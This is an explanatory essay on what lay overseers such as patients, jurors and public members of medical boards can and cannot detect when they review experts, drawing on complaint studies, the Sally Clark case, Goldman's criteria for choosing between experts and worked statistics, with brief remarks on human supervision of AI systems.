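# What non-expert overseers can and cannot detect when they review experts

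## Why it is hard to judge people who know more than you

Non-expert oversight is the review of professional work by people who lack the profession's training and often cannot tell good work from bad. Patients, clients and citizens do this when they complain about a doctor, a lawyer or a police officer. So do jurors when they weigh expert testimony, and the public members of medical boards, the state bodies that license and discipline doctors in the United States. People who check the answers of AI systems are increasingly in the same position. Outsiders have these roles because professionals who judge only one another may go easy on colleagues, and because the public suffers when the work is bad.

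In about 2002, Colorado's medical board received a complaint about the care of a woman from a rural community who had gone to her doctor with light bleeding and then miscarried. She ended up in a Denver hospital, frightened and feeling abandoned. According to *Public Members* (2002), an article in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*, the doctors on the board's panel turned immediately to the medical questions and concluded that her physician had acted properly. The public members pointed out that he had communicated badly and shown little understanding of what she was going through. The board took no disciplinary action but sent him a detailed confidential letter of concern.

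The public members noticed something the doctors had passed over, but they took the doctors' word on the medicine itself. If the physician had missed a warning sign, a distraught patient's letter would probably not have revealed it to them. John Lewis, a retired appeals judge who was a public member of North Carolina's medical board from 2007 to 2013, described this limit in the board's *Striking the right balance*. He wrote that a lay person "misses an enormous amount" of what explains a missed diagnosis, and that independent expert opinions do not solve the problem because competing opinions are easy to find. Lewis was defending a board on which doctors hold most of the seats, so he was not neutral, but his experience as a judge and board member gives his account some weight.

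### Services the buyer cannot judge

Economists use the term information asymmetry when one side of a deal knows more than the other about what is being sold. Buyers can often learn the quality of a good themselves, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, sort goods by when they do. Drivers know the quality of petrol before they stop for it, shoppers learn the quality of clothes by inspecting them, and drinkers learn the quality of a wine after paying for it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced a further class, credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying them. Medical treatment, legal advice and car repair are the usual examples. The seller typically both diagnoses the need and supplies the remedy, so the buyer has to take both on trust.

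*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) gives the example of a driver whose new brake pads work well. The driver has evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but no good evidence that the old ones needed replacing. Asking friends how often their mechanics recommend new pads helps little, because the friends drive different distances on different roads. A proper answer would require a large sample of drivers randomly assigned to mechanics. As *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes, the customer is therefore still uneasy after paying the bill, wondering whether the work was necessary or whether anyone did it at all.

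Clients also find it hard to judge their lawyers. Rosenthal (1976), in *Evaluating the Competence of Lawyers*, describes a study of 60 Manhattan residents who had each recovered at least $2,000 for a personal injury. Rosenthal wrote up the facts of each claim (the injury, the lost income, the strength of the case on liability, the defendant's insurer) and gave them to five specialists: two plaintiffs' lawyers, two insurance claims agents and a lawyer who had worked for both sides. Each specialist put a dollar value on the claim without knowing the actual recovery. In 44 of the 57 cases compared, or 77%, the client had received less than the panel's average. The clients knew how much they had received, but that didn't tell them what a better lawyer would have obtained. The panel's average is only an estimate, even though it took five specialists to produce, and a low recovery is not always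 the lawyer's fault. Rosenthal adds that leading commercial law firms watched their own young lawyers for at least five years before deciding which were good enough to become partners.

### Misconduct anyone can recognise, and errors only experts can

The Colorado panel faced questions about both visible misconduct and technical error, a distinction that matters for every form of oversight. Visible misconduct is wrongdoing that an untrained person can recognise once they see it, such as theft, insult, neglect or sexual abuse. A technical error is bad work that only someone with the relevant training would recognise as bad. Visible misconduct can still go unnoticed for years if it happens in private, but a witness or a camera can give the overseer the access they lack. More access does little to help an overseer detect a technical error, because they may have the whole file and still not see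 it.

The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Rosenthal remarks that clear inadequacies are easier to spot than differences in quality among acceptable work, so a bad enough error may be obvious to anyone. Some ethical breaches, on the other hand, are hard for non-experts to recognise. Even lawyers dispute whether a defence lawyer must bring forward evidence that damages the client. In *In the Public Interest* (2013), the sociologist Ruth Horowitz, who served on medical boards in Delaware and New York, argues that technical discussion leaves public members unsure of themselves and reluctant to question the doctors. Public members can do their job when the discussion stays on evidence and legal soundness.

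In November 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two infant sons. Watkins reported in *Conviction by mathematical error?* that the forensic evidence conflicted and the jurors split ten to two. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had told them that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like Clark's was 1 in 73 million. He had made a purely technical error by squaring a published frequency for one such death, roughly 1 in 8,500.

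Squaring is the right method for two independent events, such as two rolls of a die. But cot deaths in one family may share a genetic or environmental cause, which would make a second death more likely after a first. If a shared cause made a second death ten times more likely, the figure would be 1 in 7.3 million. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) called the calculation invalid for this reason. It also warned that even a correct figure would not be the probability that Clark was innocent, because two murders in one family are also very rare, and the jury had to compare the two explanations. A juror who checked the multiplication would have found it correct and could not have seen either problem from the number itself.

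The aftermath also shows that detecting a fault, deciding whether it is misconduct, and punishing it are separate tasks, though they are often confused. Statisticians had publicly exposed the flaw by 2001. Clark's father complained to the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, and in July 2005 its panel found Meadow guilty of serious professional misconduct and struck him off the medical register. A High Court judge quashed that order in February 2006. The Council appealed to restore the finding, though not the striking-off, according to the Court of Appeal's *Meadow v General Medical Council* (2006). Five years after the flaw became public, senior judges still disagreed about whether it was misconduct, and the Council lost by two judges to one, according to the Judicial Communications Office's *Media summary of Judgment* (2006).

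Lay people may have more to offer on the second and third tasks than on the first. *Public Members* gives a hypothetical from Joseph Leming, a former president of Virginia's medical board, who said similar cases had come up in practice. A gastroenterologist keeps half of each patient's painkillers for himself. The doctors on the board at first see this as a mistake, but not a terrible one, since the patients got some medication and nobody saw them writhing. The public members are appalled. Both groups have the same facts but disagree about how much a betrayal of trust should count, which is not a medical question.

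### Choosing between two experts

When overseers cannot judge the work, they can try to judge the expert. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In 1901 the American jurist Learned Hand raised the same problem about juries, noting that courts call experts because jurors lack the knowledge, and then ask the jurors to choose between the experts (Hans, 2025, *Juries Judging Science*). The modern discussion starts from *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), in which a novice hears two people make conflicting claims in a field where the novice has no opinions, or none reliable enough to use. A specialist can use their own knowledge to test a colleague, but the novice needs other evidence. Goldman lists five kinds: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

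An expert's arguments are of limited help to a novice because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice has no way to find out whether they are true. The novice also struggles to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. But a novice can watch how two experts, Smith and Jones, respond to each other. If Smith answers everything Jones raises, and Jones never manages to answer Smith, then Smith probably knows more. Goldman calls this "dialectical superiority" and treats it with caution, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. Levy is more pessimistic and expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. Levy bases this prediction on how public disputes look, such as the one over climate change, and experiments can test it.

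Counting the experts on each side seems safer, but Goldman shows with some simple probability that extra voices may add nothing. Suppose that expert X believes 80% of the true claims in some field and 20% of the false ones. Learning that X believes a claim should multiply the novice's odds on it by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, which takes someone from even odds to 80% confidence. Now Y agrees with X. The odds rise again by this ratio:

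P(Y believes the claim, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes the claim, given that X does and it is false)

If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same for true and false claims. If Y instead ran a separate experiment and is as reliable as X, the ratio is 4 again, and the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. A hundred experts who took their view from one teacher therefore provide only as much evidence as one expert, and a small independent group can outweigh them.

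So the novice needs to know where the opinions came from. Goldman thinks a novice can often presume some independence among scientists, who have reason to criticise one another. Levy replies that scientists also constantly, and properly, depend on one another. They rely on co-authors whose work they cannot repeat and on theories from neighbouring fields. The healthy amount of reliance varies from field to field, and judging it takes training in the field. People who reject a scientific consensus know that scientists rely on one another, and regularly attribute the consensus to groupthink.

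Credentials are the easiest way to judge competence, and jurors rely on them too. A degree or licence means that established experts once examined its holder and were satisfied, which gives some protection against impostors. But it does little to show which of two well-qualified people is right, and in long-running disputes both sides can usually produce someone eminent. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who supported campaigns that cast doubt on established science. Credentials may also be a poor guide to skill. Rosenthal cites a 1956 study of general practitioners in North Carolina that found no relation between how well they practised and their medical school, age or years of experience, although class standing at medical school did predict performance. In the Clark case, Meadow's standing did harm. The Independent reported that the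 disciplinary panel told Meadow the misleading evidence had carried such weight because of "your eminence and authority".

Interests are easier for an outsider to check. Goldman cites research finding that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. A gap that large justifies suspicion, but it does not show which studies are wrong, and companies may simply fund studies of the more promising drugs. Very often both experts have something to gain. Levy notes that people who deny climate change accuse climate scientists of chasing grants, and that a novice cannot easily weigh that incentive against an oil company's money. The worst case for an outsider is a bias that a whole discipline shares, because it also affects the other experts and the credentials.

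Goldman places the most hope in track records. To score an expert's past answers, a novice has to know the right ones, and Goldman points out that these can become obvious later, even if only an expert could have given them at the time. In 2000 few people could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone in the street there will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must have some expertise, and a novice can establish this without learning any astronomy. A novice can judge a mechanic in the same way, by whether the repaired cars start. Once novices have verified a few experts like this, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train and recommend.

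Checking an expert's track record works when a non-expert can see whether the work succeeded, but credence goods are services whose success the customer can't see. The driver can tell that the mechanic fitted new brake pads, but not whether the car needed them. Goldman concedes that a juror has no chance to look up a witness's past results. In the hardest disputes, experts also disagree about what counts as success. Levy's example is the COVID lockdowns, whose harms and benefits are still in dispute. Levy adds that when a track record is easy to read, it has usually settled the argument already.

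Levy concludes that novices lack the expertise needed to use any of the five criteria well. People do use them, but mainly to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones, and people who start with bad sources do this just as readily. This argument is persuasive for a lone citizen watching a televised row about vaccines, but weaker for institutions. A court can compel an expert to disclose who is paying them, and a regulator can hire a second specialist or collect results on a thousand patients, so outsiders can learn some facts that would otherwise stay hidden. Levy also allows, in a footnote, that choosing between two worked-out answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one. How much less is an empirical question, and the answer bears on whether people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

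### Measuring what an overseer catches

Judging how good an overseer is requires two numbers. The hit rate is the share of real misconduct that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of proper conduct that the overseer flags. Both are needed because a board that found every doctor guilty would have a perfect hit rate, but it would also flag all proper conduct.

Oversight bodies tend instead to publish the share of complaints they sustain, meaning those they find proved (New York's police board says "substantiated"). This share is not a reliable sign of whether a board is vigilant or is whitewashing misconduct, as an invented example shows. Two boards each hear 1,000 cases, of which 100 involve real misconduct. Board A has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, while Board B's rates are 35% and 10%. Both boards sustain 125 complaints, or 12.5%.

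| | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders caught, out of 100 | 80 | 35 |
| Innocent professionals wrongly found guilty, out of 900 | 45 | 90 |
| Total cases sustained | 125 | 125 |
| Offenders missed | 20 | 65 |
| Share of sustained cases that are correct | 64% | 28% |

Both boards sustain 12.5% of their cases. Board A catches more than twice as many offenders and wrongs half as many innocent people, and nothing in the published figure would reveal it. The arithmetic behind this is short. If *m* is the share of cases that involve misconduct, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

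share sustained = *m* × *h* + (1 − *m*) × *f*

A reader cannot work out three unknown numbers from the one that is published. The sustained rate can also change while the board's skill stays the same. If only 50 of next year's 1,000 cases involved misconduct, Board A would sustain about 88 of the 1,000, and its rate would fall from 12.5% to under 9%. The formula also covers only cases that reach the board. If only a quarter of all misconduct led to a complaint, Board A would catch 20% of all misconduct, not 80%.

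Working out *h* and *f* requires ground truth, an independent measure of whether misconduct or error really occurred. The example stipulates it, but real boards almost never have it. Courts have the same problem. Hans says a central difficulty of jury research is that many cases have no single correct verdict, even when scientists testify. Researchers therefore use substitutes. Some ask the trial judge how he or she would have decided, although judges also make mistakes and may understand the science no better than the jury. Others convene a panel of specialists, as Rosenthal did. The cleanest method is an experiment in which the researcher plants the error and so knows the answer in advance, although the conditions differ somewhat from real life.

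Outsiders review experts in several ways, which differ in the evidence they give the outsider and in how well anyone has measured the results:

- complaints from patients, clients and citizens
- public members who sit and vote on medical boards
- nonlawyers who take part in the discipline of lawyers
- civilian bodies that investigate the police or review police investigations
- body cameras and other recordings
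- jurors who assess expert witnesses, with or without opposing experts, cross-examination and deliberation
- audits and outcome statistics
- AI systems that argue against each other before a human judge

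## What complaints from patients, clients and citizens reveal

A regulator usually first hears of bad work through a complaint. To complain, the victim has to notice that something went wrong, blame the professional and decide that complaining is worth the trouble. Cases drop out at every stage, and technical errors are especially likely to go unnoticed.

### Cases that never reach a finding

Patients are fairly good at noticing that a recovery has gone badly. *Outcomes of vaginal hysterectomy for uterovaginal prolapse* compares how 791 women and their surgeons rated the same recoveries. Patient and surgeon agreed in 73% of cases, and when they differed, the woman usually reported more trouble. But in five of the 11 recoveries that surgeons called severely complicated, the woman reported a minor complication or none. One woman who reported none had bled inside her abdomen.

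Patients can also be satisfied with a result despite a complication. In *The Postsurgical Clavien–Dindo Classification in Minor Surgery Can Improve Perception and Communication*, which covers eyelid operations, surgeons were dissatisfied with 36.8% of the results that involved a complication, while patients were dissatisfied with only 3.5%. These figures don't measure negligence, since complications also follow faultless surgery. Patients may know that they bled and still be unable to tell whether the surgeon was at fault.

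The best evidence on how many victims take action comes from New York. Brennan, Leape and Laird (1991) estimated that medical care injured 98,609 of the 2.67 million patients who left the state's hospitals in 1984, and that 27,179 of these injuries involved negligence. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) then matched the records of a random sample of about 31,000 patients with statewide malpractice claims data. Reviewers had identified 280 patients in the sample with injuries caused by negligence, and eight of them had filed a claim. Weighted to represent the state, the share who filed was 1.53% (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%).

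A malpractice claim is a demand for money, so this figure leaves out patients who complained to the hospital or the medical board without suing. It also doesn't separate people who never knew about the negligence from people who knew but took no action. Even so, a regulator who relied on malpractice claims would have heard about very few negligent injuries.

Most of the claims in the sample did not involve a negligent injury as the reviewers defined it. The statewide estimates put the proportion that did at roughly 12%, since 1.53% of the 27,179 negligently injured patients would have filed about 416 of the state's 3,570 claims. Only 1% of all patients had suffered a negligent injury, so on these figures a negligently injured patient was about 13 times as likely to claim as anyone else, although the wide interval makes that ratio very uncertain. A claim was therefore some evidence of negligence,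 but so few negligently injured patients claimed that the lack of a claim was almost no evidence of good care.

Other victims complain and then drop out. In Chicago, a civilian who accused a police officer had to swear an affidavit before the investigation could proceed, and officials warned that lying could lead to prosecution for perjury. *Good Cop, Bad Cop* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2019) uses the city's records to examine how well civilian allegations predict serious misconduct. Roughly 55% of allegations ended because nobody swore the affidavit, and the city sustained only 2.4% of all civilian allegations.

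Rozema and Schanzenbach found no significant difference between sworn and unsworn allegations in how well they predicted which officers would later face civil rights lawsuits. Sworn allegations should have predicted better if the affidavit rule filters out baseless accusations, as its supporters argue. The study used allegations from 2007 to mid-2010 and lawsuits from then until 2014, and the best predictions came from giving the two kinds of allegation roughly equal weight. The data were noisy enough to hide a modest difference, but Chicago was closing more than half of its cases under the rule with no visible gain in accuracy.

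### What clients think of their lawyers

Lawyers' clients know how little they can judge. In Vanilla Research's *Quality in Legal Services Research*, one consumer said that clients "just hope and presume" that a qualified professional will get it right. Grant (2021), in *Consumers' Experiences of Legal Services*, a review for the legal regulator in Victoria, Australia, found the evidence thin but concluded that clients' satisfaction may partly reflect the outcome of the case and how well they got on with the lawyer.

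In *Contesting Professionalism*, Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson (2003) compared clients' opinions with those of experts. They evaluated a pilot scheme that ran in England and Wales between 1997 and 1999, in which legal aid paid for advice on matters such as debt, housing, employment and welfare benefits. Some of the advisers were solicitors, and others worked for non-profit agencies staffed almost entirely by nonlawyers. In a postal survey, 70% of the solicitors' clients rated the service excellent or very good.

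Seven experienced solicitors, chosen from 170 applicants, reviewed a separate sample of closed files. They marked each file on a five-point scale, with "threshold competence", the minimum acceptable standard, as the midpoint. They rated a quarter of the files handled by solicitors below that standard, 21% as inadequate professional service and 4% as non-performance, the lowest mark.

Those two results alone do not prove that clients overlooked bad work, because the other 30% of clients, who gave lower ratings, could have been the ones with the bad files. But only 13% of solicitors' clients called the service poor or very poor. Even if all of them had substandard files, nearly half of the substandard work would have been done for clients who rated the service fair or better. This calculation assumes that the two samples are comparable, which is doubtful because only 28% of clients answered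 the survey and the reviewers visited larger firms, which were probably better than average.

Clients' ratings were more useful for comparing groups. Of the nonlawyers' clients, 76% rated the service excellent or very good, six points more than among the solicitors' clients. The reviewers also rated the nonlawyers higher, placing 41% of their files above the threshold against 24% of the solicitors'. The gap in clients' ratings was much smaller, and it fell just short of statistical significance after Moorhead and colleagues adjusted for other influences on satisfaction. The reviewers placed about a quarter of each group's files below the threshold. *What clients know* (2003), a companion paper by the same team, is about how clients' perspectives relate to legal competence.

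The team also tried a method that required less of lay people, who did not have to evaluate the law. They trained four people from acting and market research to pose as clients, and sent them to 45 of the organisations with invented problems. These visits produced evidence that no file contained. The pretend clients could report directly on how long they waited and how the adviser treated them. They also wrote down the advice as accurately as they could, and the expert reviewers then judged whether it was right.

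A columnist in Slaw, a Canadian online legal magazine, objects that it would be "absurd and patronizing" to treat clients as unable to assess their lawyers at all. Clients can recognise much of good service without expertise, and LawPro, an insurer of lawyers, has long reported that errors of law are not the most common cause of claims against them. The point about service is fair, but the insurance figures are weaker support because they include only failures that somebody noticed, and clients notice unreturned calls more readily than overlooked legal arguments.

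### Complaints in bulk

One complaint is weak evidence, but a regulator that keeps every complaint can look for professionals who attract far more than their share. *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints* (Bismark, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) covers 18,907 complaints that patients made to health ombudsmen in Australia between 2000 and 2011. About 61% concerned clinical care, and 23% concerned communication. Three percent of practising doctors accounted for 49% of the complaints, and 1% accounted for a quarter.

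Luck alone would produce some of this clustering. The study's figures imply that about a fifth of doctors received at least one complaint and that those doctors averaged nearly two each, or roughly 0.4 per doctor across the profession. If complaints had fallen at random at that rate, the 3% of doctors with the most complaints would still have received about 17% of the total. The actual share was almost three times as large, so doctors must differ in some lasting way.

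Past complaints also predicted new ones. After a third complaint, a doctor had a 57% chance of another within two years. After a fifth, the chance was 79%, and doctors with ten or more were almost certain to receive another within a year. The pattern barely changed when Bismark and colleagues kept only the more serious complaints, such as those about poor clinical care or sexual contact. But the ombudsmen generally did not rule on whether complaints were justified, so the study predicts which doctors will receive complaints, not necessarily which ones practise badly.

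A regulator who wants to act on such records has to separate bad professionals from unlucky ones. Suppose one police officer received ten complaints in five years and another received two in one year. Both have a raw rate of two a year, but the second record is much easier to get by bad luck, because two unfortunate encounters are enough. Ranking officers by raw rates would therefore fill the top of the list with officers who have short records.

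Empirical Bayes shrinkage is the standard remedy. It pulls each person's rate towards the average for the whole group, and pulls harder when the record is short. The calculation starts from a prior, a distribution describing how true complaint rates vary across the force. In this example the prior is a Gamma distribution with parameters 2 and 4, a lopsided curve with most officers at low rates and a tail of officers at high ones. Its mean is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 complaints a year. If complaints arrive at random at each officer's own rate, the best estimate of that rate is

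estimated rate = (2 + complaints) ÷ (4 + years)

The prior adds the equivalent of two complaints and four years to everybody's record. The first officer's estimate is 12 ÷ 9 = 1.33 complaints a year, and the second's is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.

| Complaints | Years observed | Raw rate per year | Estimated rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.0 | 0.22 |
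| 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.40 |

The same result can be written as a weighted average of the officer's own rate and the group's:

estimated rate = *w* × raw rate + (1 − *w*) × 0.5, where *w* = years ÷ (years + 4)

The officer's own record gets a weight of 20% after one year and 56% after five. The last row of the table shows that shrinkage also raises low estimates towards the average, because a spotless first year is weak evidence that an officer is better than average.

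The method is called empirical because the prior comes from the data. If every officer had the same true rate, yearly complaint counts would vary only by chance, and under the usual model of random arrivals (the Poisson distribution) their variance would equal their mean. If the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.625, the extra 0.125 must come from real differences between officers. A Gamma distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 0.125 has a second parameter of 0.5 ÷ 0.125 = 4 and a first parameter of 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is the prior above. Without the extra variance, the method would give every officer the same estimate, and the complaint records could not be used to tell officers apart.

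### Allowing for caseload and assignment

Shrinkage adjusts for chance but not for some jobs attracting more complaints than others. A surgeon who operates twice as often has twice as many opportunities to upset someone. In *What Impact Do Medicolegal Complaints Have on Canadian Plastic Surgeons?*, surgeons who did more operations a year had more complaints, and annual volume and years in practice were the only factors that stayed significant in the full analysis. Bismark and colleagues measured complaints per doctor rather than per patient treated, so some of the doctors in their 3% may just have been very busy.

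*Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators* gives Australian figures that show how misleading raw complaint rates can be. Male health practitioners drew 41.3 complaints per thousand years of practice and female practitioners 8.8, a ratio of almost five to one. After adjustment for profession, age, location and working hours, the ratio fell to 1.5, because most of the apparent gap came from men and women doing different jobs.

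A regulator that knows the caseload can correct for it by replacing the years in the formula with years of average workload, so an officer who handled twice the usual number of encounters for five years counts as having worked ten. Ten complaints then give an estimate of 12 ÷ 14 = 0.86 a year at a normal workload, down from 1.33. Specialty is harder to correct for, because it affects what patients can see as well as how often they are at risk. In Bismark and colleagues' data, anaesthetists had a 35% lower risk of repeat complaints than general practitioners. This may be because they are more careful, but also because their patients are asleep and see less of their work.

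In Chicago, the main concern was that an officer's district could affect how many allegations the officer received. Civilian allegations ranged from 0.17 per officer a year in the quietest district to 0.62 in the busiest. Rozema and Schanzenbach therefore estimated how many allegations an officer would normally attract, given the district, the period, and the officer's age and experience. They then shrank the difference between the actual and expected numbers, and shrank it more when it was less reliable. The principle is the same as in the Gamma example, though the formula differs.

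To check the correction, they looked at 780 cases in which an officer moved to a new district. The excess complaints followed the officers almost exactly, whereas they should have disappeared after the move if the old district had caused them. For each additional allegation that an officer's record elsewhere predicted, relative to new colleagues, the officer received 0.98 more (standard error 0.17).

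This test rules out the district as the main explanation, but not the officer's own habits. Police organisations argue that complaints measure hard work, because an officer who makes many stops and arrests will annoy more people. Such an officer would presumably stay just as active after a transfer. Rozema and Schanzenbach therefore looked at two kinds of allegation that do not arise from stopping civilians. The 1% of officers with the worst records of civilian complaints later received about twice the average number of internal allegations, such as neglect of duty, and about four times the average number of off-duty allegations, which include drunk driving and domestic violence. Hard work does not explain these allegations, though it may still account for some of the civilian complaints.

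The method adjusts for the district by comparing officers with colleagues working in the same place at the same time, so it would identify nobody as unusual in a district where all the officers behaved equally badly.

### What the worst records predict

Rozema and Schanzenbach scored officers on allegations from 2002 to 2008 and counted the civil rights lawsuits against them from 2009 to 2014. Among the 80% of officers with the lowest scores, those with a moderate number of complaints were about as likely to be sued later as those with none. The risk rose steeply only among the highest scorers. The top 1% generated almost five times as many payouts as their colleagues and over four times the damages.

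Lawsuits are an imperfect measure of misconduct because they too depend on a civilian who noticed it and was willing to pursue it. An officer whose victims stay silent will look good on both allegations and lawsuits. But lawyers could not have used the allegation records to choose whom to sue, because those records were not public until late 2015.

The 1% of Chicago officers with the worst complaint records numbered about 120. The researchers estimated that replacing them with average officers would have saved the city over $6 million in six years. Chicago paid nearly $50 million a year in police misconduct cases over that time, so the saving would have been about 2% of the total. Complaints identified officers with a much higher risk, but the thousands of other officers caused most of the damage. Jason Van Dyke, who shot and killed Laquan McDonald in 2014, had received 20 allegations in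 the preceding five years and ranked in the worst 3%. To include him, the department would have had to look closely at about 360 officers, nearly all of whom would never do anything comparable.

Complaints also tend to accumulate late. Bismark and colleagues warn that each complainant probably represents many other unhappy or injured patients who said nothing, and that by the time a doctor has several complaints, most of the harm has already happened. Fewer than 500 doctors accounted for a quarter of the complaints in their data. Regulators could retrain or restrict that many doctors, but only after patients had identified them by complaining.

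Patients' complaints might also reveal something about technical skill, even when the patients cannot judge it. The Vanderbilt Center for Patient and Professional Advocacy collects complaints about more than 60,000 American physicians and flags those with far more than their peers (*Unsolicited Patient Complaints Following the 21st Century Cures Act Information-Blocking Rule*). Cooper, Guillamondegui and colleagues (2017) linked these records to the results of operations on 32,125 patients at seven academic medical centres in *Use of Unsolicited Patient Observations to Identify Surgeons With Increased Risk*. They counted the complaints against each surgeon in the two years before an operation, so a patient's bad result could not have caused the complaints that predicted it.

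After adjustment, patients of the quarter of surgeons with the most complaints had 13.9% more complications than patients of the quarter with the fewest. Cooper and colleagues suspect that surgeons who treat patients disrespectfully also communicate badly with the colleagues they operate with. The earlier complaints may also have come from patients whose operations had gone wrong, in which case poor skill would explain both. *Unsolicited Patient Complaints and Industry Payments for US Physicians* (Park, Domenico and colleagues, 2025) found that physicians with worse complaint scores were also more likely to accept payments from industry. Few patients would have known about those payments when they complained.

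The Vanderbilt centre funded the surgical study, and many of its authors work at the university, so an independent replication would be useful. The effect is also small. About 11% of all patients had a complication, and a 13.9% increase on that is roughly one and a half extra patients in every hundred. A hospital could not discipline a surgeon over a difference that small, but it could use the complaints to decide whose operations another surgeon should review first.

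## Public members on medical boards

Complaints about American doctors go to state medical boards, and doctors hold most of the seats on nearly all of them. Critics of this arrangement fear regulatory capture, in which the people a regulator is supposed to control end up controlling it. A captured board might keep newcomers out of the profession, which raises doctors' incomes, and go easy on the doctors already in it. From the 1980s onwards, states added more public members to their boards, partly to guard against this.

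### How a board decides a case

In *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, Allensworth and Gallagher (2025) describe how boards usually handle a complaint. A doctor working for the board as a consultant reads the complaint and decides whether it describes improper practice. If it does, investigators collect patient files, interview witnesses and subpoena documents. Another doctor, or a panel with a majority of doctors, then decides whether to go further. The board's attorney may send a private warning letter or bring formal charges. After bringing charges, the attorney usually tries to negotiate a settlement, which the board has to approve.

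A case that does not settle goes to a hearing that resembles a trial. In most states the board, or a small panel of its members, decides what happened, whether the doctor broke the rules and what the penalty should be. Elsewhere an administrative law judge hears the evidence and proposes a decision, but the board makes the final one. A court can overturn a penalty on appeal but cannot make it harsher.

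Public members therefore tend to see cases late, when they vote on settlements or sit on hearing panels. By then, doctors have already closed the cases that they thought involved acceptable medicine. An audit of Georgia's board, which Allensworth and Gallagher cite, found that only about 2% of complaints led to public discipline, and that private letters outnumbered public actions by about eight to one. If a reviewing doctor overlooks a technical error or dismisses neglect or cruelty, the public members will probably never see the file. Most could not have spotted the technical error anyway, but they could have objected to the neglect or cruelty. Settlements limit them further, because the two sides negotiate the statement of facts as well as the penalty.

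### Who the public members are

Wojcieszak (2021), in *Consumer background and composition on state medical boards*, found that public members made up at least a quarter of the voting members on nearly half of the boards. More than half of all public members had no measurable medical experience or background, including in patient safety. Public members make up a smaller share of the national bodies that accredit, assess and certify doctors, averaging 9% to 15% according to Johnson and colleagues (2019) in *The Role and Value of Public Members in Health Care Regulatory Governance*.

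Governors usually appoint board members, often after consulting the state medical association. Allensworth and Gallagher say little is known about how governors pick the public members, but suspect that many of the seats are political rewards. The work is essentially unpaid. Heretick, who was a public member in Virginia, reports in *The Role of Public Members on State Medical Boards* (2010) that public members also get little training. In a 1992 survey of public members on licensing boards, only 7% said anyone had offered them leadership training. By 2010, more than 80% of public members on medical boards wanted continuing training, and fewer than half of the boards provided it.

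Reformers disagree about what public members lack. Wojcieszak discusses the need for a medical background, especially in patient safety. That would help public members question the doctors about technical errors, but it could weaken their independence. Johnson and colleagues describe public members who come to identify with the profession or with their colleagues on the board over time, and people who have spent their careers in hospitals may start out identifying with them more. Allensworth and Gallagher think the missing expertise is legal. In their view, most disciplinary cases involve either non-technical misconduct, such as selling prescriptions, or lapses as gross as fusing the wrong vertebrae, and the hard part is deciding what to do about them.

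### Whether boards with more public members discipline more doctors

*Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (Law and Hansen, 2010) tested the capture theory on 65 boards, using data from 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003. There are more boards than states because some states regulate osteopathic doctors separately. The boards took an average of 7.05 disciplinary actions a year per 1,000 doctors, counting everything from reprimands to revoked licences.

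If doctors have captured the boards, discipline should rise when outsiders gain seats or when politicians gain control over a board's decisions and budget. A rival theory predicts that boards do better when they are independent of politicians. Medical associations donate to politicians, who may then prefer weak enforcement, while professional regulators care about their reputation and may want to do the job properly.

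Simply comparing states would not settle the matter. A state that worries about bad doctors may appoint more public members and also hire more investigators, and the comparison would then credit the public members with the investigators' work. Law and Hansen dealt with this by using fixed effects, which amounts to fitting the following equation:

discipline rate = board's own baseline + national effect of that year + effects of the board's current make-up + state conditions + chance

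The baseline accounts for everything about a board that stays the same over the decade, such as a strict tradition or a broadly worded statute. The year effect accounts for changes that affect all boards at once. The remaining variation shows whether a board's discipline changed, relative to other boards, when its make-up changed.

In an invented example, Board A goes from 10% public members to 30%, and its rate rises from 6 to 9 actions per 1,000 doctors. Over the same years, Board B keeps the same members, and its rate rises from 10 to 12. The estimated effect of the new public members is the difference between the two increases, (9 − 6) − (12 − 10) = 1 extra action per 1,000 doctors, so Board B's higher overall rate doesn't affect it.

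The main estimates for total discipline were as follows, with the effect of public members rescaled here to a realistic change.

| Change at the board | Extra actions per 1,000 doctors | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes organisationally independent of the state government | 1.66 | 0.90 |
| Gains one board member per 1,000 doctors | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| Gains one full-time employee per 1,000 doctors | 0.28 | 0.16 |
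| Raises its share of public members by ten percentage points | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Independence raised discipline by nearly a quarter of the average, but the estimate is significant only at the 10% level and comes entirely from boards that switched between full independence and partial oversight by another state department. The result for board size is statistically stronger, but it is the effect of adding one board member per 1,000 doctors, which would mean 30 more members in a state with 30,000 doctors. The staffing estimate is also significant only at the 10% level.

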